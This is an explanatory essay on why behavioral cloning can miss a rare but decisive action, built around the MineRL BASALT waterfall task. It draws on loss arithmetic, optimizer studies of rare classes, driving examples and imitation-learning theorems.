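# Why imitation learning misses rare, decisive actions

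## What imitation learning is and how it can miss the decisive action

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine by example. Engineers record an expert doing a task and train a model to do the same, instead of writing rules for the task or a score for the model to maximize. They use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing agents, and the first stage of training a large language model works on the same principle, with text as the recorded behavior. A characteristic failure of the method is that a model can copy nearly everything in the recordings and still leave out the one action that completes the task.

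A clear case comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. In 2021 researchers led by Rohin Shah, then at UC Berkeley, ran the MineRL BASALT competition, in which teams built agents for four Minecraft tasks that had no built-in score. In one task, MakeWaterfall, the agent started in steep hills and had to build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it. The agent carried two buckets of water, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone, according to *MakeWaterfall*, the task page on AIcrowd, which hosted the competition. Minecraft has no camera, so throwing a snowball counted as taking the picture. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that one bucket is enough for a large waterfall under the game's physics. The agent therefore only had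 to find a good ledge, empty a bucket, walk to a viewpoint and throw the snowball.

The organizers gave every team between 40 and 80 recordings of people doing each task, along with a starter agent trained to imitate them. On MakeWaterfall, the starter agent walked to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but did not typically make one. Shah and colleagues presumed that this was because the "place water" action was a tiny fraction of what the human players did. On the competition's AIcrowd page, the organizers similarly called the failure unsurprising because the players spent most of their recorded time navigating the hills. They reported no experiment to test this explanation.

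### How the agents did

People judged the agents because no program can decide whether a waterfall is beautiful. A contractor watched videos of two agents in the same generated world and chose the agent that had better completed the task. The organizers gathered thousands of these choices and converted them into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates a player's skill from wins and losses. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final ratings, adjusted so that zero is the average. On the waterfall task, the starter agent was rated −0.43 and the winning team, KAIROS, was rated 2.81. No other team was rated above 0.21.

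The KAIROS team won by using imitation learning only for navigation and scripting the waterfall itself. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team removed every action except movement from the recordings and trained a network on what remained. A second network, trained on about 82,000 hand-labeled images, recognized when the agent stood at the top of a mountain. A script then had the agent stack some blocks for extra height, look down, empty the bucket, walk away, turn around and throw the snowball.

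The team then ran a comparison with seven judges and 268 paired videos across the four tasks. On MakeWaterfall, the purely imitative agent scored 15.2 for completing the task, the KAIROS agent 26.5 and human players 24.4. Some of the players had been unable or unwilling to do the task as described, which helps to explain why the KAIROS agent outscored them. A fourth agent had learned no navigation from the demonstrations. It wandered at random and ran the same waterfall script as the KAIROS agent when it reached a mountaintop, yet it scored 23.2, far above the purely imitative agent. The scripted agents also had a routine for climbing out of water, so the waterfall script may not account for the whole gap.

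The imitative agent did less badly when the judges chose which agent behaved more like a human, scoring 21.3 against 26.5 for the people. Each rating is uncertain by about two points because there were so few judges, but the pattern fits the organizers' description of an agent that had learned how people behave during the task without learning its purpose.

### The terms, by way of the waterfall

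A *policy* is a model that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The starter agent's policy took in the pixels of the player's view and put out key presses and camera movements. A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert doing the task, as a sequence of observations and actions. The BASALT recorder stored one observation and one action at every game tick, 20 times a second.

*Behavioral cloning* means training a policy by supervised learning (learning from examples labeled with the right answer) to predict the demonstrator's action at each step. *ACT-JEPA* (2025), a paper on training policies from demonstrations, describes it as the most common method of imitation learning. The BASALT starter agent was a simple example. It predicted the player's action at each instant from a single frame, with no memory of earlier frames.

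The usual training penalty is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action that occurred. Take the instant at which a demonstrator empties the bucket. A policy that gave this action a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. One that gave it a probability of one in a thousand incurs 6.9, and one that was certain of it incurs nothing. Training adjusts the policy to make the average penalty over all recorded steps as small as possible. *LM-GRASP* (2026) gives the standard formula, which can be written out as a sum over the recorded steps:

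$$J(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here *N* is the number of recorded steps, *o*ₜ is the observation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is what the expert did at that step, and π is the policy with its adjustable parameters θ. The expert need not be a person. In *LM-GRASP*, it is a search program that puts jobs in a good order, and the policy learns to place the next job as the program would. The formula has no term for whether the jobs end up well ordered or whether a waterfall exists at the end.

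The pour can be a very small part of a demonstration. For the following year's competition, the organizers collected a much larger set of recordings, described in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). It includes 4,176 MakeWaterfall episodes with an average length of 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps at 20 steps a second. If a player pours once and the action takes a single step, it makes up 0.06% of an average episode. In 98% of these episodes the player ended the recording deliberately, which *BEDD* counts as success, so nearly every demonstration should contain a pour even though the action is rare among steps.

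Most of the other steps are *filler*, where several actions, including waiting, would work equally well. A player can pass a tree on the left or the right, or stop for two seconds to look around, without making the waterfall any worse. Filler can still cause problems. *ACT-JEPA* lists pauses, such as when a demonstrator stops to think, among the things that policies predicting one action at a time handle badly.

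The pour is a *decisive action*, an action without which the task fails, however well the rest is done. Being decisive is different from being rare. A player may jump into a pond exactly once in an episode without affecting anything. The pour uses the right mouse button, and clicking it is not especially rare. Players in the 2022 recordings did so between 20 and 40 times per MakeWaterfall episode, and Milani and colleagues treat those clicks as a rough count of blocks placed. The policy has to learn to click with the bucket in hand, at a good ledge, before any waterfall is there.

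A policy can be measured in two ways. *Open-loop error* is its prediction error on recorded data, measured without letting it act. *Closed-loop success* is how often it completes the task when its own actions determine what it sees next. A policy that predicts every step of an average demonstration correctly except the pour has an open-loop error of one step in 1,680, but its closed-loop success is zero. Conversely, a policy that goes left wherever the demonstrator went right will do poorly on the recordings but can still build a good waterfall. Engineers who watch only the training loss are tracking open-loop error, whereas the BASALT judges saw only closed-loop behavior.

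### Language models imitate text

The same terms apply to language models. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of existing text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats this as a special case of behavioral cloning. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and whoever wrote the text is the demonstrator. The penalty is again the log loss.

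Text also contains filler. Someone solving an algebra problem can write "so" or "therefore", and explain a step or skip it, without changing the answer. A minus sign halfway down may be the only token the answer depends on. Open-loop error here is the model's log loss on solutions that people wrote. Closed-loop success is how often the model reaches the right answer when it writes the solution itself, with each token it produces added to its input.

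The parallel is looser in one respect, because every MakeWaterfall recording has the same aim and anyone can check whether it was met, whereas pretraining text mixes many different aims that are seldom stated. Which token is decisive in a passage depends on what the reader wants from it.

### Why rarity may not be the answer

The 2022 competition offers some support for the organizers' guess. A team called voggite used behavioral cloning but reweighted actions according to how often they occurred, to emphasize the rare and significant ones. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that voggite's agent scored 0.43 on MakeWaterfall, against −0.23 for that year's cloned baseline. Among the entrants, only the overall winner, which scripted parts of its tasks, scored higher, with 1.21; two human experts scored 1.94 and 2.42. But voggite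 also hand-coded how the agent's behavior should change after certain trigger actions, including pouring water, so its score cannot show how much the reweighting alone contributed.

Other evidence points away from rarity as the explanation. The organizers noted on AIcrowd that an agent without memory, on seeing a waterfall, has trouble knowing whether it made the waterfall or came across it. In the demonstrations, a player with a waterfall in view has often just built it and is looking for a place to take the picture. A policy that copies this behavior but can't remember whether it has poured water would treat a natural waterfall as its own, which is more or less what the starter agent did. The team that came second in 2021, obsidian, gave its agent a memory. Shah and colleagues describe that agent as learning to place a waterfall, stay close to it and end the episode, and they call staying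 close a significant difference between success and failure. But obsidian also used a different imitation algorithm, which let the agent practice in the game, and deleted the idle steps from the demonstrations. Its score was a modest 0.21.

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), cloned policies scored 0% on MakeWaterfall. Ryu, Chen and colleagues attributed this to drift into situations unlike the demonstrations, not to the rarity of the pour.

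The same failure can therefore have at least two causes, which need different fixes. If the pour is too rare in the training data for the agent to learn it, engineers should give it more weight in training. If the agent has reached a place that no demonstrator visited, extra weight on pouring will do little, and the agent needs data from similar places.

Research on imitation offers four explanations that could apply here. The first is that the log loss is the wrong target because it counts steps without regard to their consequences, so a policy can score well while neglecting the step that matters most. The second is that the loss is sound and would produce the pour if the policy had enough data and could observe what the demonstrator knew. Drift and missing memory are both compatible with this explanation. The third is that the policy learns a shortcut. A player's next action is usually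 the same as the last one, so the policy learns to repeat itself and fails when the action should change. The fourth is that demonstrations cannot show which of their actions mattered, and a policy can learn this only from the outcomes of attempts, including failed ones.

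## First explanation: the loss counts steps, not consequences

On this view, the waterfall agent behaved as it was trained to, because the loss treated the pour like any other step even though the task depended on it.

### What training minimizes and what the task requires

The cloning loss comes from a standard statistical method, choosing the policy that makes the recordings most probable. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives it. The probability of a recorded episode is the product of the probabilities that the policy takes each recorded action and the probabilities that the world then responds as it did. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The world's terms do not depend on the policy, so they add up to a constant that has no effect on training. That leaves the average of −log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) over the recorded steps, which is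 the log loss that cloning minimizes. In the waterfall task, the discarded constant covers everything Minecraft does in response to the player, including the water running down the hill once the bucket is empty.

Now give the task a cost of 0 if a waterfall stands at the end and 1 if none does. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity, now called the performance difference lemma, that splits the gap between two policies into contributions from single steps. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) states it in terms of costs:

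$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^\star) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\, Q^\star_t(s,a) - V^\star_t(s)\Big]$$

*J* is a policy's expected total cost over an episode of *T* steps, so the left side is the learner's extra cost compared with the expert π*. *V** is the cost still to come if the expert takes over in situation *s*. *Q** is the cost still to come if the learner first takes action *a* and the expert then takes over. *Q** − *V** is how much worse the learner's action is than the expert's. If the expert plays perfectly, its action is the best one available, so no term is negative.

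The lemma sums over the situations the learner gets itself into, whereas the cloning loss covers only recorded ones. The lemma also measures each action by its consequences. Passing a tree on the left instead of the right adds nothing to the sum, while failing to pour adds 1. A player who misses one moment can usually pour a second later, so waiting adds nothing until the last step at which pouring is still possible, and that step adds the full 1. The cloning loss depends only on the probability the policy gave each recorded action, so an unexpected turn around a tree and a missing pour incur the same penalty if those probabilities were equal.

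Theorists can connect the two quantities only loosely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that a cloned policy's shortfall over *T* steps is at most *TCu*ε. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the expert's situations, and *C* is the largest factor by which it visits any situation more often than the expert does. Consequences enter through *u*, the largest shortfall that any single mistake can cause, which is one worst-case value used for every step. Suppose a policy makes one error in an episode of 1,200 steps, so ε is 1/1,200. Even if *C* has its smallest possible value of 1, a *u* of 1 makes the bound equal to 1, which is total failure. The bound is the same whether the error was a detour or the missing waterfall.

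### A 1,200-step episode

Suppose a 60-second episode has 1,200 steps, one of which is decisive. A policy that gets only that step wrong is 99.9% accurate but never succeeds.

Log loss penalizes missing the pour more heavily than accuracy does. A policy that gave the pour a probability of one in a million would incur 13.8 nats when it occurred (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural). The policy can reduce this loss by learning how often people pour, even if it doesn't learn when they pour. If it gives the pour a probability of 1/1,200 at every step, it incurs 7.1 nats at the step where the pour happens and about 1 nat in total for the probability it gave to pouring at the other 1,199 steps. Learning exactly when to pour could therefore reduce the loss by at most another 8.1 nats per episode.

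Suppose also that the loss on filler is 1 nat per step, which corresponds to giving the player's actual movement a probability of about 37%. Filler then adds 1,199 nats to the loss per episode, and reducing that by 1% lowers the loss by about 12 nats. This slight improvement in predicting how people move around hills lowers the loss by more than learning the decisive action perfectly would.

The table compares four policies on the assumption that a pour at any point in a particular three-second window would work. Each policy samples its actions from its own probabilities.

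| Policy | Loss on whether to pour (nats) | Loss on filler (nats) | Total (nats) | Chance of pouring in the right three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the pour evenly over the episode | 8.1 | 1,199 | 1,207 | 5% |
| The same, but predicts filler 1% better | 8.1 | 1,187 | 1,195 | 5% |
| Knows the right three seconds | 5.1 | 1,199 | 1,204 | 63% |
| Knows the exact step | 0 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 100% |

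The second policy has the lowest loss and hardly ever builds a waterfall in the right place. The third policy's chance of success is more than ten times higher than the second's, and its loss differs from the first policy's by only 3 nats. If the policies instead always took their most probable action, only the fourth would ever pour.

These figures depend on how predictable the filler is. If its loss is below about 0.7 nats a step, learning the pour reduces the total loss more than a 1% improvement on filler does. Real filler may well have a loss that low, since players mostly hold down the same keys from one twentieth of a second to the next. Even then, the pour would be a small part of the total, and an engineer watching the average loss would struggle to tell whether the policy had learned it.

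### Rare cases are slow to learn

Learning a rare action lowers the average loss only slightly, and it can also take much longer. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. A case that makes up a thousandth of the data has only a thousandth of the weight in determining that direction.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues measured the effect in text by training GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text, and tracked the loss on each group. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a sample of the data, the model learned the frequent tokens but made little or no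 progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 updates, the loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training. Under Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers for neural networks, the loss fell in every group.

Rare words might be inherently harder to predict, so the team tested frequency separately, with images. They started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images of each digit, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by stamping small barcodes into the corners of existing images. Half of the data then came from common classes and half from rare ones. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. Gradient descent stalled on the barcoded images only when other classes were a thousand times more common. When the team trained on the barcoded images alone, so that all classes were equally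 common, it reached negligible error within 200 updates.

A toy problem in the same paper shows why. Give each class *k* its own parameter *w*ₖ, whose correct value is zero, and let the class count in the loss in proportion to its frequency πₖ. With step size α, gradient descent leaves this much error after *t* updates:

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t \, w_k^{(0)}$$

A larger step size would speed up learning for the rare classes, but a step size much above 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common class, makes that class unstable. If we treat all filler in the 1,200-step episode as a single class, the step size can be about 1. The filler parameter then reaches its correct value in one update, while the pour parameter still has 37% of its initial distance left to cover after 1,200 updates.

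Adam does better because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. The frequency πₖ scales both the update and the estimate, so it cancels out. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, keeps only the direction of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Kunstner and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on a simplified problem in which all examples of a class are identical. They proved that under a continuous-time version of gradient descent, the loss on a class shrinks in proportion to 1/(πₖ*t*), so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times longer to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

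How much this matters depends on the spread of frequencies. Kunstner and Bach (2025) analyzed a simple model that predicts each word from the one before in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. They assumed Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows only with its square root. When the frequencies fall off much more steeply than in Zipf's law, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

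Adam shortens the delay for rare cases without removing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model of 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented people, such as where they were born and who employed them. The commonest person had 196,608 training examples, and each of the 16,384 rarest had six. They compared SGD and Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that breaks the gradient of each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so that the frequent facts do not dominate. After 10,000 updates, the models got the first token of the answer right this often:

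| Training examples per person | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| 6 | 13% | 26% | 98% |

This experiment resembles the waterfall more closely than the experiment with rare words does. Many of the invented people share an employer, so the answers are common, but the pairing of an answer with a name is rare. The pour is likewise a common click in a rare situation.

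Rarity may not be the whole reason for Muon's lead. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), small models trained on simple stories learned both rare and frequent tokens faster with Muon than with Adam. But *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) ties part of the gap to uneven data. It measures the normalized curvature of the loss along each update, because sharper curvature limits how large a step is safe. As the researchers made token frequencies more uneven, this curvature rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon.

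These results apply to a single decisive action with three qualifications. First, an engineer may not notice the slow learning. Rare words together make up a large share of any text, so a model that learns them slowly has a visibly poor average loss. But Kunstner and colleagues point out that when one class outnumbers another by 99 to 1, slow learning of the smaller class barely affects the average. The loss curve could therefore suggest that training was finished when the policy had not learned to pour. Second, gradient descent did fit every class in their experiments when it ran long enough. Third, imbalance alone is not enough to cause the delay. If every example is nearly unrelated to every other, gradient descent learns them all quickly. This exception is unlikely to apply to the waterfall agent, because game frames recorded a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical.

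### Losses that settle between stopping and going

A policy for a car or a robot arm often outputs a number, such as a speed or a position, and engineers commonly train it to minimize the distance between that number and the expert's. The average of the recorded values minimizes the squared distance, and the median minimizes the absolute distance. Either can be a poor action when experts do one of two very different things.

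Suppose that, in situations that look the same to the policy, 30% of drivers brake and travel 5 meters in the next two seconds, while 70% carry on and travel 20 meters. Under squared error, the best prediction is 15.5 meters, a distance that no driver traveled. Under absolute error, it is 20 meters, and the car would brake only if more than half of the drivers in such situations did.

*Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the development of a driving system called DIVA. When the car may or may not need to stop, a symmetric loss favors a prediction between the two outcomes, so the car brakes late. The paper's remedy is a loss that, only in braking situations, penalizes being ahead of the expert or faster four times as heavily as being behind or slower. This moves the best prediction from the median to the 20th percentile, so the car commits to stopping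 once the probability of a stop exceeds 0.2. The car in the example above would therefore stop.

The evidence that this remedy works is weak. On 52 difficult simulated routes, removing the asymmetry lowered DIVA's driving score from 69.3 to 65.0, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 3.9. Only four of the routes tested emergency braking, so the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect. On recorded drives, the version without the asymmetry had the smaller speed error, at 1.00 against 1.11 meters per second, so an engineer who looked only at open-loop error would have had no reason to add the asymmetry.

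A second comparison from the same work gave a clearer result. DIVA normally learns by passing its commands through a model of the vehicle and comparing the resulting motion with the expert's. When the team trained it to copy the expert's recorded commands instead, it predicted steering commands better than any other version, but its driving score fell by 7.4 points (interval 0.5 to 14.3). Copying commands may not account for the whole drop, because the change also removed some training on recovering from the wrong speed, and the recorded commands were too coarse in time to reproduce the motion exactly.

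Deviations of the same size can also differ greatly in danger. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency stop. A planned path that ends two meters beyond the human driver's may lead to a collision with the car in front, while one that ends two meters short is usually safe. Squared error penalizes both equally. In overtaking, a small sideways deviation can take the car out of its lane but adds very little to the training loss.

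An experiment on the NAVSIM benchmark tested what happens when the training target includes consequences. NAVSIM takes real driving scenes, simulates the path a policy proposes and scores the result out of 100. A collision or a departure from the road can reduce a scene's score to zero. A policy trained only to imitate scored 82.5. The same policy scored 88.8 when its target combined similarity to the human path with the simulator's score, and the share of scenes in which it stayed on the drivable area rose from 91.2% to 97.3%. Some gain was to be expected, because the policy had trained on the measure used to test it. Imitation still contributed, since a policy trained on the simulator's score alone reached 87.2 and did worse at avoiding at-fault collisions than the purely imitative one.

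In the braking example, averaging and unequal danger are separate problems. Squared error is the log loss of a policy that predicts a bell curve of fixed width, which cannot have one peak at "stop" and another at "go", so the policy averages the two. A policy that chooses from a list of speeds avoids the averaging because it can give 30% to "stop" and 70% to "go". The unequal danger is still left out, because these probabilities describe only what drivers did, not how much harm a wrong choice would have caused.

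### What the argument needs

To reach the lowest possible cloning loss, a policy must both predict the filler and learn the pour. It would then pour where the demonstrators poured. Comparing 8.1 nats with 12 therefore explains a failure only if something keeps the policy from reaching that minimum, such as too little data, capacity or training time.

Data were certainly short in the 2021 competition. With 80 recordings of 1,200 steps each, a policy sees 80 pours and about 96,000 other steps. A bound quoted in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* shows how demanding the worst case is. If an episode has *H* steps, the task has |*S*| distinct situations and the policy learns from *N* demonstrations, the shortfall of cloning is at most of the order of

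$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}$$

Ignoring constants, a task with 1,000 situations and 1,200 steps needs more than 1.2 million demonstrations before this bound guarantees anything better than complete failure. The bound treats every situation as unrelated to the others, and a network that generalizes needs far fewer. But the second term falls toward zero as the number of demonstrations grows, even though the loss doesn't measure consequences.

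Capacity matters because a network too small to learn everything reaches its lowest loss by leaving unlearned whatever would reduce the loss by the fewest nats, which in the example is the pour. Training time also matters, because engineers tend to stop when the average loss flattens, and the rare cases may have barely begun to improve by then.

If none of these limits applied, giving rare steps more weight would not improve the policy. An unlimited policy can minimize its loss separately in every situation, and multiplying one situation's loss by ten does not move its minimum. Weighting by the frequency of the action can move it, because two actions in the same situation then get different weights. This makes no difference at a ledge where every player with a full bucket pours, but if only one player in a hundred pours there, a hundredfold weight on pouring makes the policy with the lowest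 loss pour about half the time. So if reweighting the training data improves an agent, either the agent was short of data, capacity or training time, or it did better by taking rare actions more often than people do.

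## Second explanation: the loss is sound, but data and information are missing

The opposing view is that a policy fails to pour because it had too few demonstrations or lacked information that the demonstrator had. Under this view, the arithmetic of the 1,200-step episode is correct, but the loss is not the cause of the failure.

### What the log loss rewards

Statisticians use the same loss to grade forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities and a worse one by reporting anything else. The log loss meets this condition. If the expert takes action *a* with probability *q*(*a*) and the policy predicts it with probability *p*(*a*), the expected loss splits into two parts:

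$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a) + \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The first part on the right measures how unpredictable the expert is, and no policy can reduce it. The second part is zero when the policy's probabilities equal the expert's and positive otherwise. To reach the lowest loss, the policy must therefore match the expert's probabilities in every situation, including the rare ones.

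Log loss penalizes a policy for underestimating a rare action, even when accuracy does not. Suppose the expert pours in 1% of situations that look the same. A policy that gives pouring a probability of 1% and one that gives it zero are both right 99% of the time if they always predict the likelier action. The first has an average log loss of 0.056 nats per step, compared with 0.092 for a policy that gives pouring a probability of 0.01%. A policy that gives it zero has an infinite loss the first time a demonstrator pours, because −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training on this loss can leave the probability of pouring too low but cannot set it to zero.

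All of this applies only at the minimum of the loss. It doesn't establish how many demonstrations a policy needs to get near that minimum, or how well a policy near it will perform.

### A guarantee that does not depend on episode length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answered both questions under certain assumptions. Take an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that minimizes the log loss on *n* demonstrations satisfies

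$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *J* is expected total reward, not cost as in the previous section, so the left side measures how far the learned policy falls short of the expert. *R* is the largest total reward an episode can yield, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. If a finished waterfall is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, then *R* is 1 whether the episode lasts one minute or ten.

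The result rests on three assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, so it must observe all the information the expert acts on. The total reward must stay below a limit that does not grow with episode length. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural policies do, because a separate policy for each step would make log |Π| grow with the number of steps.

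The proof considers whole episodes. The learner and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. The learner's shortfall is therefore at most *R* times the probability that they disagree at least once during the episode.

The log loss controls that probability. A policy's losses over an episode add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that it would take all the expert's actions. If this total averages 0.05 nats, the policy reproduces the entire episode, including the pour, at least 95% of the time.

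The guarantee's form is more impressive than the numbers it gives. If the learner chose among only a million policies, vastly fewer than a neural network can represent, 1,400 demonstrations would limit the shortfall to about 10% at 95% confidence. With the 80 demonstrations of the 2021 competition, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

Human players also don't always act the same way in the same situation. With such an expert, the shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. But Foster and colleagues show that the slower term depends on how much the expert's random choices change the expected reward. Going left or right around a tree doesn't change the expected reward, so variation in such filler actions adds nothing to that term.

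This theorem is compatible with the first explanation. The loss does identify the right policy, but training has to minimize it very precisely. Foster and colleagues also cover a learner that only approximately minimizes the loss. For a consistent expert, the shortfall grows by roughly *R* times the excess loss per episode. By the same calculation, a policy that spreads the pour evenly over 1,200 steps is 8.1 nats above the minimum. That is far too much for any guarantee, which would require a loss within about 0.1 nats of the 1,199-nat minimum, a margin of less than 0.01%.

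In each of four tasks, the researchers recorded a trained network as the expert and then trained an imitator from random weights. They gave the imitator the same architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the totals comparable. As episodes got longer, the imitators' shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, probably because longer episodes contain more examples.

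Length mattered more in the other two tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the correct order, and imitators did worse on longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, since the expert network's weights also grew with length. Both effects were milder in the other task, where a car had to dodge obstacles on a grid.

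None of these tasks closely resembles the waterfall. Walker2d rewards progress throughout the episode, and any wrong symbol spoils the answer in the bracket task, so few steps are unimportant. The experiments support the claim about episode length, but they do not test whether cloning learns one decisive action among a thousand steps that hardly matter.

### A policy can have the right probabilities and still fail

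The theorem assumes that the policy observes what the expert acts on. Suppose instead that 100 consecutive steps look the same to the policy, and the expert acts in exactly one of them after noticing something the policy cannot see. That step varies between demonstrations, with each of the 100 equally likely.

The policy with the lowest loss gives the rare action a probability of 1% at every step. This is the correct probability given what the policy observes, so more demonstrations won't change it. If engineers have the policy always take its most probable action, it will never take the rare one.

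They could instead have it sample actions in proportion to their probabilities. It then acts at some point with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But suppose that in a particular episode the action works only during five steps in the middle, from step 48 to step 52. The policy must wait through 47 steps and then act within five:

$$0.99^{47} \times (1 - 0.99^{5}) \approx 0.03$$

It first acts in the right window in about 3% of episodes, and otherwise acts too early, too late or not at all.

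The outcome depends on what information the policy has:

| What the policy knows | Lowest possible loss over 100 steps (nats) | Acts at some point, if it samples | First acts in the right five steps, if it samples | Behavior if it takes the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes the steps | 5.6 | 63% | 3% | Never acts |
| How many steps have passed and whether it has acted | 4.6 | 100% | 5% | Waits until the end of the stretch |
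| What the expert noticed | 0 | 100% | 100% | Acts at the right moment |

Memory fixes only part of the problem. A policy that can track how long it has waited can raise its probability of acting over time, so it always acts eventually. But it still has to guess when to act, because it does not observe what prompted the expert. The BASALT starter agent saw one frame at a time, so, like the policy in the first row, it had no memory of anything that had left the screen.

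The way engineers turn probabilities into actions can also make the decisive action rarer. A common compromise is to sample at a reduced *temperature*, which makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the policy in the first row acts at some point in only 1% of episodes instead of 63%. Lowering the temperature also suppresses many bad actions in the filler, so an engineer who does it to steady the agent's movements may remove the decisive action without noticing.

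### Small errors can prevent the policy from reaching the decision

A policy may have learned the right action at the ledge but never get there. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound because each action affects what the policy sees next. One wrong turn can lead to a place that no demonstrator visited, where the policy hasn't learned what to do and is likely to make more errors. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, its total extra penalty over *T* steps can be on the order of *T*²ε.

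*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, *T*. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step, the probability that its first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If the policy never recovers, it loses all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* onward. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it loses about 69 steps on average over 1,200 steps. Over 2,400 steps it loses about 266, nearly four times as many, because it has twice as many chances to make an error and, on average, about twice as many steps left to lose when it does.

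For a task with one decisive action, the chance of reaching the moment for that action matters more than the number of lost steps. If the pour comes at step 600 and the policy makes an unrecoverable error with probability 0.1% per step, it reaches the ledge 55% of the time, so even a perfect pour cannot raise its success rate above 55%. To reach the ledge 95% of the time, it must make at most about one such error in 11,700 steps. Most mistakes in Minecraft are less serious because a player who takes a wrong turn can usually walk back, but a demonstration in which nobody gets lost does not show the policy how to do that.

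The quadratic bound is compatible with the guarantee that doesn't depend on episode length, because the two measure error differently. An average of one error in 1,200 steps could mean one error in every 1,200-step episode, in which case every episode could fail. It could also mean 1,200 errors in one episode out of 1,200, in which case almost none would fail. Ross and Bagnell's bound uses the error rate per step, so it must hold in both cases. Foster and colleagues bound the share of episodes that contain any disagreement, so a thousand errors in one episode count the same as one.

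Their guarantee also requires the learner to be able to represent the expert. If it cannot, some errors remain no matter how much data it has, and episode length can matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Drift can therefore still occur in practice, and Ryu and colleagues attributed their cloned agents' failure on MakeWaterfall to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, in which the expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached.

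### Continuous actions weaken the guarantee

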